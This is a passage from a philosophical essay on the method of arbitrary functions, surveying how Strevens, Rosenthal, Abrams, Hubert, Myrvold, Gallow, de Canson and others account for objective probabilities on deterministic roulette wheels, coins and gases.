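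Someone who knows all this should answer 1/6, since about 1,000 of 6,000 such machines would pay out on the 300th pull. The right place to apply a smooth density therefore depends on what the observer knows, as well as on which causes came first.

Tracing the inputs back to an earlier process can make the condition easier to meet, because a process that stretches differences can turn very uneven inputs into smooth ones. The doubling map, for example, halves the upper bound on a density's slope at every step. But at every stage some densities are still too steep, and a bias in the binary digits persists unchanged through all the stages.

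Strevens offers an explanation of this kind for coin tosses. The speeds of a series of tosses depend on the tosser's bodily state, the timing of the tosses, and the coin's size and weight. He argues that almost any feasible timing, with any normal coin and almost any actual bodily state, would produce a smooth spread of speeds. "Almost any" requires a way to measure the range of possibilities. Strevens denies that this measure is a probability, because people confidently say what would likely happen even when they doubt that any physical probability exists. Rosenthal replies that one can justify the measure only by studying how the initial states arise, which leads back to von Kries's earlier ranges. Werndl doubts that one can define any measure over ways of altering the world.

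Other philosophers stop the regress by treating the initial distribution as a law of nature. Gallow lists David Albert, Barry Loewer and John Roberts among them. Such a law would remove the need to explain the distribution by earlier causes, but observers would still need some reason to think the distribution was smooth.

Werndl suggests a way to check for smoothness without tracing its origin. If different people spin a wheel in different ways and all get red half the time, their densities are probably smooth, because a small change to a finely rippled density would greatly alter the frequencies. For example, if a density's ripples give red a probability of 0.82, shifting the density by a single band, 0.0028 revolutions per second, would reduce that probability to 0.18.

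Stable frequencies across different people's spins are good evidence of smoothness for ordinary roulette, but not for the carnival wheel. Its stopping positions are striped, but the pins tie the stripes to the colours, so different people's spins all give red about 5/11 of the time. Stable frequencies therefore support smoothness only if they also match the proportion calculated from the dynamics. For the carnival wheel's stopping positions that proportion is one third, and the mismatch with 5/11 would reveal the stripes.

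Werndl also describes a funnel directly above a single nail, from which balls fall to the left or right equally often. This setup has no fine bands, and the frequencies are stable only because every way of pouring the balls is roughly symmetric.

### What a rough measurement allows

Perhaps densities are smooth because people can measure speeds only roughly. For Rosenthal, this limit matters if the probabilities describe reasonable belief. Microconstancy concerns ranges that are small but "not too small", and on this reading, which ranges are too small depends on how finely we can measure and control. With several variables, a band may be very long but too thin for anyone to hit on purpose.

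A rough measurement does not make an observer's density smooth. Suppose that a speedometer reads 1 revolution per second and that its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05. By Bayes's rule, the observer multiplies their earlier density at each speed by the probability of getting this reading at that speed. That probability changes little from one band of speeds to the next, so any ripples in the earlier density remain. An observer who began with a flat density gives red a probability of 0.50 after the reading. One who began with a density proportional to 1 + cos(kv) gives red a probability of 0.82 both before and after the reading.

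Measurement errors of this size flatten the ripples in the distribution of readings by a factor of more than 10⁶⁰⁰, so no feasible number of readings could show whether the speeds have ripples. An observer who expected 82% red could usually discover their mistake within 50 spins by watching the colours instead.

Limited control works differently, because a croupier's errors affect the speed itself. Even if the croupier always aims at the centre of a red band, bell-curve errors with a standard deviation of one band keep the probability of red within half a percentage point of one half. Imprecise control therefore makes the distribution of actual speeds smooth even when the distribution of intended speeds is not. This is probably the best physical reason to expect smoothness in games of chance, but it assumes that the errors have a smooth density and do not depend on the aim in some contrived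 way, so the input problem then applies to the errors.

Smoothness may also be a standard of reasonable belief. The statistician Leonard Savage, whom Gallow quotes, expected people to agree about the colour if their opinions about the speed were "sufficiently diffuse", except for anyone who felt "quite sure of the second decimal". But diffuseness is not enough, since a rippled density can cover the same range of speeds as a flat one. *Deterministic Laws and Epistemic Chances* (Myrvold 2010) develops Savage's suggestion, and Gallow explains that Myrvold excludes rippled densities as unreasonable for anyone without good evidence about the speed.

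To support the smoothness condition, Gallow proposes that people shouldn't distinguish strongly between very similar possibilities unless their evidence does. This rule is weaker than the principle of indifference. For example, if the density can differ by up to 1% between matching points in neighbouring bands, the probability of red must be between 0.4975 and 0.5025. Over 50 bands, the density could still rise by a factor of 1.6, so two people could have very different views about whether the spin would be fast or slow.

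The rule is plausible, but it can exclude ripples only after we have agreed that speed is the right variable. Gallow applies it by comparing the credence given to a range of values with the credence given to the same range shifted slightly. Ranges of equal width in v have unequal widths in u, and anyone who applied the rule to u would give red a probability of about 0.79.

### Smooth at what time?

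A density that is smooth now will usually not be smooth later. Suppose an observer of the baker's map knows only that the state began in the left half of the square. After 20 rounds of stretching and stacking, the observer's density is made up of thin strips. Replacing the strips with a flat density over the whole square would hardly affect predictions about any coarse outcome in the future, but it would ruin inferences about the past. Traced back 20 steps, the flat density gives the left half a probability of one half, although the observer knows that the state began there.

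A gas raises the same difficulty on a much larger scale. Someone confines N molecules to the left half of a box, removes the partition and waits an hour. Because the motion preserves volume in phase space, the states the gas can have reached from the left half still fill only a fraction 1/2ᴺ of the phase space now available. An observer who adopts a flat density over all of that space therefore gives probability 1/2ᴺ to every molecule having started on the left, as it did. For 100 molecules, that is less than one in 10³⁰.

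Assuming a smooth density gives equally strange results for ordinary objects. *Reviving Frequentism* gives Boltzmann's explanation of why ice melts. The entropy of a large-scale condition, such as being half melted, is proportional to the logarithm of the phase-space volume of the states that fit it. Almost all the states of a half-melted ice cube lead to conditions of higher entropy, and so to more melting. But the laws of motion also hold in reverse. Reversing every molecule's velocity turns one half-melted state into another and preserves volume, so almost all half-melted states also came from conditions of higher entropy. A smooth density on the present state would therefore imply that the ice cube had recently formed by itself in warmer water.

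The usual remedy is to apply the smoothness condition at an earlier time. *Reviving Frequentism* describes a version due to Albert and Loewer, who combine the laws of physics with a low-entropy condition at the start of the universe and a probability distribution over the states that fit it. Today's density is then extremely uneven, because it covers only states that evolved from that low-entropy start. Predictions about melting will still be correct if the fine structure of this density has no special connection with future melting. We can check this for the baker's map by following the strips, but for real matter we have to assume it.

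For a gas in a laboratory, it is more convenient to specify the initial density at the time someone prepares the gas. Werndl thinks the method of arbitrary functions suits this case well, since different ways of preparing a gas produce different densities. But a density that was exactly smooth at the start of the universe would no longer be exactly smooth when the gas was prepared. The later density can be smooth only in the sense that it gives nearly the same predictions as a smooth one for the outcomes that interest the experimenter.

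Some of the reasons for expecting smoothness also don't apply at the earlier time. Nobody set the universe's initial state, so limited control can't explain why its initial density should be smooth. Gallow's rule about similar possibilities still applies, but as a standard for belief rather than a physical cause.

Predictions about gases may require much weaker assumptions about the initial states than predictions about roulette. *Reviving Frequentism* relies on typical behaviour, which almost all initial states produce, and states that the same behaviour is typical under any absolutely continuous measure on those states. This is too strong when the exceptional states have a small but positive volume, because a density could put nearly all its probability on them. Limiting the density's height is enough to prevent this. If exceptional states make up a fraction δ of the initial volume, and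 the density is never more than H times the flat one, their total probability is at most Hδ. With δ equal to 10⁻³⁰, roughly the figure for 100 molecules, even a density that reaches a million times the flat one would give the exceptions a probability of at most 10⁻²⁴. On a roulette wheel, a density only twice as high as the flat one could make red certain.

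## Physical chance or reasonable belief

People who know how a roulette wheel works give red a probability of about one half. This probability might be a fact about the wheel, or it might only describe what sensible people believe about the wheel. Gallow gives a reason for each view. A casino with a loaded die can't excuse itself by saying that nobody knew about the weight, so the fairness of a die seems to be a fact about the die. But a machine like Diaconis's coin flipper makes the coin land the same way every time, and the only important difference between its tosses and a person's seems to be that we know the machine's results in advance.

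Some philosophers reserve the word "chance" for worlds with indeterministic laws. Gallow considers this partly a dispute about words, which leaves open whether the probability of one half depends on physical facts, on ignorance, or on both. The rival accounts all accept the mathematics of the wheel. A physical probability distribution over the wheel's starting speeds would itself need explaining (the input problem), and the accounts differ in what they use instead.

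### Urns and presidents

The simplest physical account is actual frequentism, which identifies the probability of red with the fraction of spins that land on red. Strevens objects that this account doesn't distinguish laws from accidents, and he illustrates the objection with three imaginary universes. In the first, people draw 10,000 times from an urn whose balls are half red and half white, and about half the draws are red. The second has an identical urn, but by a fluke 90% of its 10,000 draws are red. The third contains the United States of Chimerica, which lasts 800 years and has 200 presidents, 20 of them called James.

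An actual frequentist has to accept a 90% probability of red for the fluke urn and a 10% probability that a Chimerican president is called James. Strevens regards both figures as accidents, because they would not carry over to new cases. If people had drawn another 500 balls from the fluke urn, about half would likely have been red, and the share of Jameses among further presidents would not have been especially likely to be 10%.

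Frequentism would pass the test if "likely" were defined in frequentist terms. If half of the next 500 draws were red, the fluke urn would have produced 9,250 reds in 10,500 draws, or 88%. A frequentist would then say that red had a probability of 88%, and therefore that 500 draws would very probably be about 88% red.

Strevens avoids this by reading "if A had happened, B would likely have happened" as a claim about possible worlds. The claim is true if B happens in nearly all (he suggests 95%) of the closest worlds in which A happens. These worlds match the actual one until shortly before A, when some small local change occurs, such as an offer of money for the extra draws. From then on they obey the actual laws. In nearly all such worlds, about half of the extra draws from the fluke urn are red, so frequentism fails the test.

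### Strevens's three clauses

Strevens thinks the probability of heads should consist of the facts that explain why the frequency is robust, and not of the robust frequency itself. On his definition, an outcome has probability p on a certain type of system if:

1. The dynamics are microconstant, with strike ratio p for that outcome.
2. In nearly all long series of trials on systems of that type, the actual initial conditions are macroperiodic.
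3. This macroperiodicity is robust, so it would likely have held if people had made further trials, or made the same ones in different circumstances.

Clause 2 is about a list of speeds that people actually gave the wheel, and it involves no probability distribution over speeds. To check it, we divide the range of speeds into intervals about as wide as the red and black bands, count the spins in each, and join the counts with a line. If the line is nearly flat from each band to the next, red must have come up in about the proportion p.

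Checking this can take many spins. Strevens treats 500 coin tosses as a long series, but 500 spins of the 36-arc wheel can be too few. Suppose people spin it at about 1 revolution per second, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The middle 95% of their speeds would cover about 140 bands, with an average of only three or four spins in each, so the counts would be very uneven. Reducing the random unevenness to around 10% would take about 100 spins per band, or roughly 15,000 in total.

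Clause 3 relies on the same facts Strevens uses to explain why the speeds of coin tosses are smoothly distributed. Most of these facts are about human bodies, but some are statistics about how people and their surroundings actually vary, so the definition would still include some frequencies without clause 2.

The facts that make macroperiodicity robust also explain why actual speeds are macroperiodic, so Strevens considers dropping clause 2. A wheel could then have a probability even if, by a fluke, its actual speeds were not smooth, or if the world contained too few spins to make a long series. But a probability might then neither predict nor explain anything that actually happened. Strevens lets readers keep the clause if they think a probability must have empirical significance, or drop it if they think a probability should be compatible with any sequence of results.

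His own objection to frequentism favours dropping clause 2. He meant the fluke urn to show that a long run of 90% red needn't change the probability. But if a wheel produced such a run because its speeds happened to bunch on the red bands, clause 2 would leave red with no microconstant probability.

Strevens must also specify which spins count as trials of the same type. He imagines a wheel with 1/√2 (about 71%) of its rim painted red, and sees no reason to treat its spins separately from those of ordinary wheels. He therefore groups spins by what explains the smooth distribution of their speeds, which for most wheels is the human hand. This group excludes spins by a trickster who controls the speed well enough to get red 75% of the time. For those spins, red has no microconstant probability, although it could have a probability of 0.75 derived from a physical distribution over the trickster's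 speeds, if one exists.

### Ranges, collections and typical runs

Rosenthal, who develops von Kries's idea of ranges, leaves actual spins out of the definition. In effect he keeps only Strevens's first clause, so the probability of red is the strike ratio. In place of an initial distribution, he uses the ordinary measure on the space of possible starting states.

This gives a probability even to a wheel that nobody ever spins. But it doesn't depend on which speeds occur, so red has a probability of one half on the trickster's wheel too. Gallow quotes a suggestion by Rosenthal, which Rosenthal doesn't finally endorse, that in such cases we should look further back until we include the influence we missed. Here that would mean treating the trickster's hand as part of the system. This seems right for the trickster, but not for Gallow's slot machine.

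Marshall Abrams's mechanistic probability, like Strevens's account, uses actual inputs. Roughly, Abrams considers many large collections of inputs, each produced by one person or in one place, and looks for a single way of weighting the possible inputs that makes most of the collections macroperiodic. The probability of red is then the total weight of the inputs that lead to red. The actual inputs determine the weights, but the definition does not use how often red actually came up.

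In *Reviving Frequentism*, Mario Hubert identifies probability with the long-run frequency that almost all initial conditions would produce. A thousand spins have a thousand starting speeds, which together make one point in a thousand-dimensional space. If each small block of this space divides evenly between the possible sequences of colours, 99.86% of the space's volume gives between 450 and 550 reds. "Almost all" refers to volume, not probability. Under this typicality frequentism, the fluke urn's 90% would be the product of a very unusual initial state, so the urn's probability of red would still be one half. The drawback is that a single spin has a probability only as a member of a long run.

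### People who disagree about the speed

Leonard Savage interpreted the initial density as a particular person's opinion. Robertson and Franklin (2024), in *Objective Credences, Epistemic Chances, and Explanations of Time Asymmetry*, imagine two such people. Alice thinks every speed within some range is equally likely, and Bob thinks the speed is probably close to one value. Suppose Alice's range runs from 1 to 1.5 revolutions per second, while Bob has a bell curve centred on 1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.05. On the 36-arc wheel, each gives red a probability within 0.003 of one half. For Savage, the one half is objective only in that people with different opinions about the speed nearly agree on it.

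Savage died before he finished his article, and Gallow finds three problems with what he left. Some people assign probabilities that rise and fall sharply across nearby starting speeds. Others misunderstand how the wheel works, so the probability they give red doesn't match the probability they give the speeds that lead to it. And most people have no opinion about the starting speed, or even about which quantities determine the result. If the probability of red were just the value people agree on, there would often be no such value.

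### Myrvold's epistemic chances

Myrvold (2012), in *Probabilities in Statistical Mechanics*, replaces people's actual opinions with the opinions that reasonable people could have. His definition starts with a class C of credence functions, which assign degrees of belief to a system's initial state and are reasonable given the information people can get. The system's actual dynamics carry each credence function P forward to a later time T, giving P_T. If there is a number λ such that

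|P_T(S) − λ| < ε for every P in C

then λ is the epistemic chance of the proposition S. The tolerance ε is the largest difference that we are willing to ignore, and S usually concerns something that people could feasibly measure.

Myrvold applies this to a wheel with n arcs that turns without friction from a known starting position. After t seconds, the probability that the pointer is at a red arc differs from one half by at most πV/(2nt), where V is the total variation of the density over angular speed. With 36 arcs and a time of ten seconds, the difference is within a tolerance of 0.01 for every bell curve with a standard deviation of at least 0.056 revolutions per second. If all reasonable densities have a total variation no greater than that of the narrowest such curve, red has an epistemic chance of one half.

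The same thing happens with a toy machine from Myrvold's *Beyond Chance and Credence* (2021), in which a ball moves along a line and is driven towards the ends. Robertson and Franklin describe two zones, one twice as wide as the other. The motion makes the ball more likely to be in the narrower zone, although someone might expect to find it in the wider one. Even if the hand that places the ball shakes by only a nanometre, 32 steps are enough to produce this result.

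An epistemic chance differs from a credence because it can have a value that nobody knows. It comes from applying the actual dynamics to reasonable credences, and people may not know those dynamics or be able to do the calculation. Myrvold imagines an oracle that can calculate perfectly but doesn't know the system's state. Someone who trusts the oracle should have credence λ in S on the supposition that the oracle would recommend λ. That person can then learn about epistemic chances by repeating an experiment, just as people learn about the bias of a coin.

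Myrvold also warns against trying to turn ignorance into knowledge. He cites a physics textbook by E. Atlee Jackson, which assumes that all microscopic states with the same energy are equally probable and calls this assumption "little more than a reflection of our total ignorance". Yet its predictions agree with experiment, and Myrvold argues that ignorance alone couldn't produce this success. Two people can be equally uncertain about the first toss of a coin even though only one has a definite view about the coin. Someone who thinks that every bias is equally likely and someone who is sure that the coin is fair both give heads a credence of 1/2, but the first gives two heads in a row a credence of 1/3 and the second gives it 1/4.

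Epistemic chances aren't purely physical either. As with the baker's map, reversible motion can't remove every difference between two credence functions, so their agreement depends on limiting which credences and measurements we consider. For a gas that has settled down, physicists use an equilibrium distribution, which ignores how the gas started. Myrvold therefore treats it as a convenient substitute for the complicated distribution that anyone's initial credences would have evolved into. Both distributions give nearly the same predictions for feasible measurements.

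The probabilities could instead come from quantum mechanics. Myrvold (2014) discusses this alternative in a survey also called *Probabilities in Statistical Mechanics*, but considers it unnecessary. Determinism wouldn't rule it out, since Bohmian mechanics is deterministic and reproduces the usual predictions of non-relativistic quantum mechanics. In *Beyond Chance and Credence*, Myrvold argues that the probabilities in Bohmian mechanics can't be mere credences either, because people can be wrong about their values and can test them by experiment.

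Critics object that beliefs have no place in physics. Myrvold replies that thermodynamics already depends on what people can do. Following James Clerk Maxwell, he holds that the distinction between heat and work exists only because people can't track and control individual molecules. But he accepts that a gas spreads out because of its dynamics and initial conditions, not because of human ignorance. The explanation is linked to the credences because, if some process could reliably prepare gases that shrink back into a corner, reasonable people would have to take that possibility seriously.

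Reasonable credences also treat the past and the future differently. If you find a faded photograph on your desk, it may once have been glossy, or it may have assembled itself from a pile of dust. A glossy photograph would quite probably fade, whereas dust would almost never form a photograph, so the evidence strongly favours the view that it was once glossy. Myrvold concludes that we can avoid absurd beliefs about the past without Albert and Loewer's low-entropy assumption, because we should never have applied the equilibrium distribution to the past. Robertson and Franklin find this persuasive, but they point out that Myrvold takes for granted that people have records of the past and none of the future, which Albert and Loewer were trying to explain.

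Robertson and Franklin prefer to call Myrvold's probabilities "objectified credences", because the word "chance" suggests an explanation of why the world behaves as it does, and his account mainly explains why people should expect that behaviour. They also report that Myrvold is sceptical of purely physical accounts like Strevens's, which he compares to getting "soup from a stone". This is too harsh, because Strevens adds facts about the speeds people produce, and about the bodies that produce them, to the dynamics. He does not, however, include any facts about what people ought to believe.

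### Credences before any evidence

Gallow accepts most of Myrvold's account but thinks it lets evidence alter chances. Suppose someone gives you excellent reason to believe the next spin will land on black. You might then reasonably have a density over speeds with a peak on every black band. The tip changes how confident you should be, but it doesn't change the chance of black, whether or not the tip is misleading.

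Gallow therefore uses only reasonable initial credences, meaning those that someone could reasonably have before getting any evidence. The chance of an outcome is the credence that such a person would give to the initial conditions that lead to it, supposing that the relevant equation of motion is correct. He allows that it may be indeterminate whether this credence is 0.49999 or 0.50001, as long as it is definitely not 0.6.

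This leads to a version of David Lewis's Principal Principle, on which if you learn that the chance of an outcome is x, and the rest of your evidence is admissible, your credence in the outcome should be x. Gallow derives it by first splitting the claim that red has a chance of one half into a claim about how the wheel works and a claim about what it is reasonable to believe initially. Given how the wheel works, it lands on red exactly when its speed lies in a red band, so the two must have the same credence. He then assumes that someone who learns that a reasonable initial credence in red is one half should adopt that credence. Evidence is admissible if it wouldn't change this credence. A report that the speed was between 4.15 and 4.16 metres per second is inadmissible, because it would favour one colour.

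The assumption about learning what is reasonable is the most doubtful step. Some philosophers think that being told something false about what is reasonable shouldn't change what you believe, and Gallow admits that his derivation won't persuade them. The derivation also depends heavily on his definition of admissibility, which excludes exactly the evidence that would make the principle fail.

The principle does solve the problem of which chance to follow in the slot machine case. Gallow accepts that a payout on the 300th pull has a chance of 1/1000 relative to one equation of motion and 1/6 relative to another. Someone who knows that exactly one of the six candidate seeds pays out has evidence about the seed that is inadmissible for the chance of 1/1000 but admissible for the chance of 1/6. That person should therefore follow the chance of 1/6, even though both chances exist.

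Barry Loewer has asked how anyone's ignorance could help to explain the behaviour of a gas. Gallow replies that it doesn't, because the dynamics alone explain it. He imagines tossing a euro coin and a pound coin 1,000 times each. The euro lands heads between 470 and 530 times, and the pound never does. A reasonable person who knew the dynamics would have had about 95% credence in a result like the euro's, and almost none in the pound's. If a good explanation must show that a result was to be expected, only the euro's result has one. These facts about credence show why the explanation of the euro's result is good, but they aren't part of it, just as an argument's validity isn't one of its premises.

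### Is chance in the map?

*Chance is in the Map, not the Territory* (Herrmann, ben_levinstein and Mohseni, 2025), a LessWrong forum post, argues that people can reason about chances without believing that chances exist. The map is a person's picture of the world, and the territory is the world itself. The argument uses a theorem by the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti about exchangeable beliefs, in which the order of results doesn't affect their probability. Someone with such beliefs about draws from an urn of red and blue marbles, for example, considers "red, blue, red" as likely as "blue, red, red".

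Exchangeable draws needn't be independent. Someone who thinks every proportion of red is equally likely gives each sequence of two reds and one blue a probability of 1/12, whatever the order. After 100 reds in a row, this person gives another red a probability of 101/102, whereas someone who treated the draws as independent would learn nothing. De Finetti proved that anyone with exchangeable beliefs about an endless sequence must reason exactly as if the sequence had some unknown chance, which they were gradually learning. Herrmann and colleagues think a doctor who gives a treatment a 60% chance of success need only be summarising such beliefs after seeing many patients. They also suspect a link with Wentworth and Lorell's natural latents, but leave it for later work.

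A commenter, TAG, objected that finding chance in our model of the world doesn't show that it is absent from the world itself, since it could be in both. Another, quiet_NaN, agreed that uncertainty about a chaotic deterministic system is in our model, but thought that uncertainty about a quantum measurement is in the world. Herrmann largely accepted this, replying that the theorem doesn't rule out chances and shows only that ordinary statistical reasoning doesn't need them. The theorem supports this claim, which is weaker than the one in the post's title.

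The commenter cubefox raised a more serious objection for the wheel, pointing out that someone could give a perfectly symmetrical coin a 10% chance of heads. Exchangeability allows this, and a person who was certain of the 10% would keep believing it through any number of tosses. The method of arbitrary functions, by contrast, derives a particular number from the way the coin or wheel moves. cubefox also noted that people say things like "I thought the probability was low, but it was actually high", which makes little sense if a probability is only someone's degree of belief. Gallow and Myrvold can make sense of it, since people can be wrong about what it is reasonable to believe.

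Exchangeability also depends on what a person knows. The commenter transhumanist_atom_understander noted that someone with information about the starting conditions of each coin flip may not have exchangeable beliefs about the results. The same applies to a player who times every spin of a wheel.

De Finetti's theorem is exact only for infinite sequences, as Cole Wyeth noted. Suppose an urn contains one red and one blue marble, and someone draws both. The two possible orders are equally likely, so the beliefs are exchangeable, but independent draws with a fixed but unknown chance of red could not guarantee one marble of each colour. Herrmann replied that any finite exchangeable sequence is like drawing without replacement from an urn whose contents are uncertain, and that the difference between this and independent draws with an unknown chance becomes small in long sequences.

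### A wheel spun twenty times

Strevens mentions a world with only 20 coin tosses, and a wheel works equally well as a test. Suppose people build a single 36-arc wheel, spin it by hand 20 times, get 14 reds, and never spin a wheel again. A wheel whose spins were independent and equally likely to land on red or black would give at least 14 reds about 6% of the time, so the result isn't very surprising.

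| Account | What replaces a physical distribution over speeds | Probability of red |
|---|---|---|
| Actual frequentism | Nothing | 0.70 |
| Strevens, with clause 2 | Actual speeds in long series, and what makes their smoothness robust | None |
| Strevens, without clause 2 | What would make smooth speeds robust | 0.50 |
| Rosenthal | The range of possible speeds | 0.50 |
| Abrams | Large collections of actual speeds | None |
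| Hubert | What almost all initial conditions would produce | 0.50, for a longer run |
| Savage | People's actual opinions | About 0.50 if their opinions are diffuse |
| Myrvold | Credences that are reasonable on the available information | 0.50 |
| Gallow | Credences that are reasonable before any evidence | 0.50 |
| Herrmann and colleagues | Exchangeable beliefs | Depends on the person |

Where an account gives no probability, the reason is that 20 speeds are too few. If the same world also contained thousands of spins on other wheels, Strevens would count those too, because human hands produced all the spins. Red would then have a probability of one half, even with clause 2. Abrams's account could include the other spins too. But it is odd that the probability of red on one wheel should depend on whether anyone ever built another.

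Twenty spins are also too few for us to learn much from Hubert's account about what happened. Only about half of the possible combinations of starting speeds give 9, 10 or 11 reds, so a frequency near one half is not typical of such a short history. Between 5 and 15 reds is typical, since almost 99% of the combinations give a result in that range, but the range is too wide to be very informative. To get a probability of one half, Hubert has to consider what would have happened if people had kept spinning.

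On Myrvold's and Gallow's accounts, the short history affects what people can learn but not what the chance is. Someone who knew nothing about the wheel's dynamics, and initially thought every epistemic chance of red equally likely, would give red a probability of 15/22, or about 0.68, after seeing the 20 results. Someone who knew the dynamics would still say one half. The first person is reasonable but doesn't know the chance.

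Suppose that a trickster secretly made all 20 spins, with enough control to get red 75% of the time, and that nobody could find out. Everyone's reasonable credences about the speed would still be smooth, so red would still have an epistemic chance of one half on Myrvold's definition. On Strevens's account, red would have no microconstant probability, and anyone who thought it had one would be mistaken about the world.

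## Whether robustness makes a probability objective

Strevens and Myrvold would describe the trickster's wheel differently, but both think its dynamics help to make the probability of red objective. In *Objectivity and the Method of Arbitrary Functions*, Chloé de Canson (2022) argues that the dynamics, as such, do not. She accepts the theorem about the wheel, and she allows that the probability of red may well be objective.

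Calling a probability "objective" can mean that it describes something outside anyone's mind. It can also mean that the probability is the correct credence, so that anyone who disagrees is mistaken, or that it is robust, meaning that it hardly changes when the probabilities of the underlying details change. De Canson argues separately against each version of the claim that these probabilities are objective.

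There seems to be no published reply to her paper, and PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, lists only two citations of it. But the works she criticises already contain much of a possible reply.

### What the theorem is about

According to the theorem, any probability function p with a smooth density over the wheel's starting speeds assigns a probability of about one half to the speeds that lead to red. De Canson points out that this is pure mathematics until someone specifies what the symbols represent. The bands represent the wheel's motion and its paint, but p could represent the frequencies of speeds in a long run of spins, in which case about half the spins had speeds that lead to red, or it could represent Alice's credences, in which case she is about 50% confident that the next spin will have such a speed. The theorem holds either way, so it can't make the probability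 a fact about the world.

Strictly, the theorem's probability function, p, applies to sets of speeds, not to the colour red. One could define a second function, P, by setting P(red) equal to p(speeds that lead to red). P would then either take its interpretation from p or need a different one, and the theorem supplies only a number in both cases. De Canson concludes that the method has no bearing on whether objective probabilities are possible in a deterministic world.

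This objection resembles the complaint in *Reviving Frequentism* that the method explains probabilities by probabilities, but goes further. Even if someone could justify a particular density over speeds, the probabilities derived from it by the theorem would just have whatever interpretation that density already had.

De Canson's argument succeeds against the theorem taken by itself. Strevens concedes that the method needs "some probabilistic material to work with", so his definition combines the strike ratio with facts about actual speeds. If there is also a physical probability distribution over speeds, he allows a second probability of red, "derived" from that distribution, and he holds that the two probabilities agree wherever both exist. De Canson's argument fits the derived probability well, but the strike ratio is a proportion of speeds and would be one half whatever p represented.

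She could reply that treating a proportion as a probability is itself an interpretation from outside the theorem. That is true, but Strevens supplies the interpretation openly, in a definition that refers to the wheel's dynamics. Someone who wants to reject the definition has to find a fault in it, such as its dependence on how we measure speed, rather than object that the theorem doesn't imply it.

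### Odd balls and white balls

Suppose Beth gives red a credence of 1/3 and Carl gives it 1/2, on the same evidence. If credences about red are objective in the second sense, at least one of them is mistaken, but neither need be irrational. Two people who don't know the chance of an event may both reason perfectly from their evidence and still have incorrect credences about it.

Myrvold claims that the dynamics "lead all reasonable credences" about the wheel to one half. De Canson replies that the theorem's role ends before Myrvold introduces epistemic chances. Any obligation to adopt those chances comes from a further principle about what people ought to believe, not from the wheel.

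She then tries to construct a better argument for him, using an urn of six balls numbered 1 to 6. The odd balls are white and the even ones blue, but the person drawing doesn't know this. This person gives each odd ball a credence of 0.1, and so gives drawing an odd ball 0.3. A trusted source has said that white and blue are equally likely, so the person gives drawing a white ball 0.5. But drawing an odd ball and drawing a white ball are the same event, so the person has two different credences in it. Philosophers call this a Frege case, after Gottlob Frege. The person hasn't reasoned badly, but the two credences can't both be correct.

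The same can happen with a wheel. Someone's density over speeds may give the black-producing speeds a probability of 1/2, while a rumour about brakes under the red arcs leads him to give black 1/3, so he too has two credences in one event. De Canson argues that this violates a general norm against having different credences in the same event. The norm applies equally to an urn, where the connection between numbers and colours involves no motion.

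As de Canson notes, this norm has an awkward consequence. Julian is 75% confident that it will rain tomorrow, and certain that it will rain on the next rainy day. If it does rain tomorrow, then tomorrow is the next rainy day, so he has two credences in the same event. By the same reasoning, anyone who gives red a credence of one half just before a spin that lands on red is mistaken, because they are certain that the next red spin will be red. Under this norm, every credence between 0 and 1 is therefore incorrect, including the one half it was supposed to support. De Canson leaves the problem open.

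The norm could be repaired by applying it only when some lasting fact about the system connects the two descriptions, such as the colours of the balls or the way the wheel slows down. It would then no longer count against Julian. The wheel's dynamics would also help determine which credences conflict, though no more than the colours of the balls do in the urn case.

The norm also doesn't bring different people's credences closer together. Suppose a second person gives every ball a credence of 1/6. Once both people know the colours, the first should give white 0.3 and the second 0.5, and both are consistent. With the wheel, by contrast, people with very different densities over speeds give red nearly the same probability. Myrvold's definition depends on this agreement, which the urn doesn't produce.

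### A larger urn

Adding a smoothness condition like Gallow's to the urn would make people agree about the colours, but it would do so by making them nearly agree about the balls. If credences in neighbouring balls may differ by at most 1%, everyone must give white a credence of about one half. But with six balls, no one may then think ball 1 more than about 1.05 times as likely as ball 6.

With 1,000 balls, the same rule allows much more disagreement. One person could think ball 1 was 20,000 times as likely as ball 1,000, and another could think the reverse, but both would still have to give white a probability of about one half. The wheel is insensitive in the same way, and this insensitivity requires many fine alternations.

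The frequency of red depends entirely on the microscopic details of the spins, but in *Less is Different* Butterfield thinks this dependence doesn't help explain the example, because it is unrelated to how a fine partition evens out the peaks and troughs of a density. In the six-ball urn, the colour also depends entirely on the number, without any such evening out.

The larger urn supports de Canson's argument, since its pattern of colours is as static as before. Poincaré's theorem would also have supported it, because the theorem concerns only where the wheel stops and how the wheel is painted. Whether Buffon's needle crosses a line likewise depends only on where the needle lies. De Canson is therefore right that the insensitivity comes from a suitable coarse-graining, a map from many fine details to a few outcomes, and that dynamics are only one source of such maps.

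But she goes too far in concluding that dynamics play no role in making the wheel's probabilities robust. If a brick breaks a window, the brick is still the cause, even though another heavy object might have done the same. The dynamics also affect the probabilities' values. On the carnival wheel, the pins raise the probability of red from 1/3 to about 0.45 without any change to the paint.

Motion can also make the alternation finer, as when a croupier spins harder or a chaotic system runs for longer, whereas the urn's pattern never changes. Smoothness is easier to justify for speeds than for numbered balls. Nearby speeds come from nearly the same push, so an unsteady hand is about equally likely to produce either. The numbers on the balls are only labels, so there may be no reason to think balls 507 and 508 are about equally likely to be drawn.

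Strevens looks for the basis of a probability in "the properties of the physical dynamics that produce it". It is enough, then, that this wheel's dynamics have the right property, and an urn's could have it too.

Before de Canson's paper, Filomeno made a more radical attempt to do without dynamics. In *Stable regularities without governing laws?*, he asks whether the method's stable patterns could arise in a world with no laws guiding its development. He argues that the particular laws don't matter as long as the motion is chaotic. He then replaces the chaotic motion with a randomly generated path, in which each state is independent of the others. But he doubts that his conditions are completely non-dynamical. His formal model is also a sequence of independent trials with probabilities already assigned, so it only weakly supports the idea that dynamics are dispensable.

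### Stable but not therefore correct

De Canson denies that robustness is a kind of objectivity, even if dynamics make the probability of red robust. She compares the wheel with a chaotic system, in which a slight change to the starting state leads to a very different outcome. She argues that the chaotic system's properties are less stable and harder to work out than the wheel's, but no less objective.

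This comparison confuses the sensitivity of outcomes with the sensitivity of their probabilities. On the wheel, too, a slight change of speed turns red into black, but the probability of red stays stable when the density over speeds changes. In a mixing system, the probabilities of coarse outcomes eventually become stable in the same way. A wheel with two large arcs and a gentle push would be a better example for her. The share of reds in 1,000 such spins would depend heavily on how people happened to push, but it would still be a fact about those spins.

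A probability can also be robust without being correct. Every density that is smooth enough in speed gives red a probability of about 0.50, but if the densities are smooth in the contrived variable u instead, the figure can be 0.79. Each figure is robust within its own class of densities, but they can't both be the correct credence for the same spin. We therefore need a reason other than robustness to prefer speed to u. De Canson's conclusion is right, although her chaotic example doesn't establish it.

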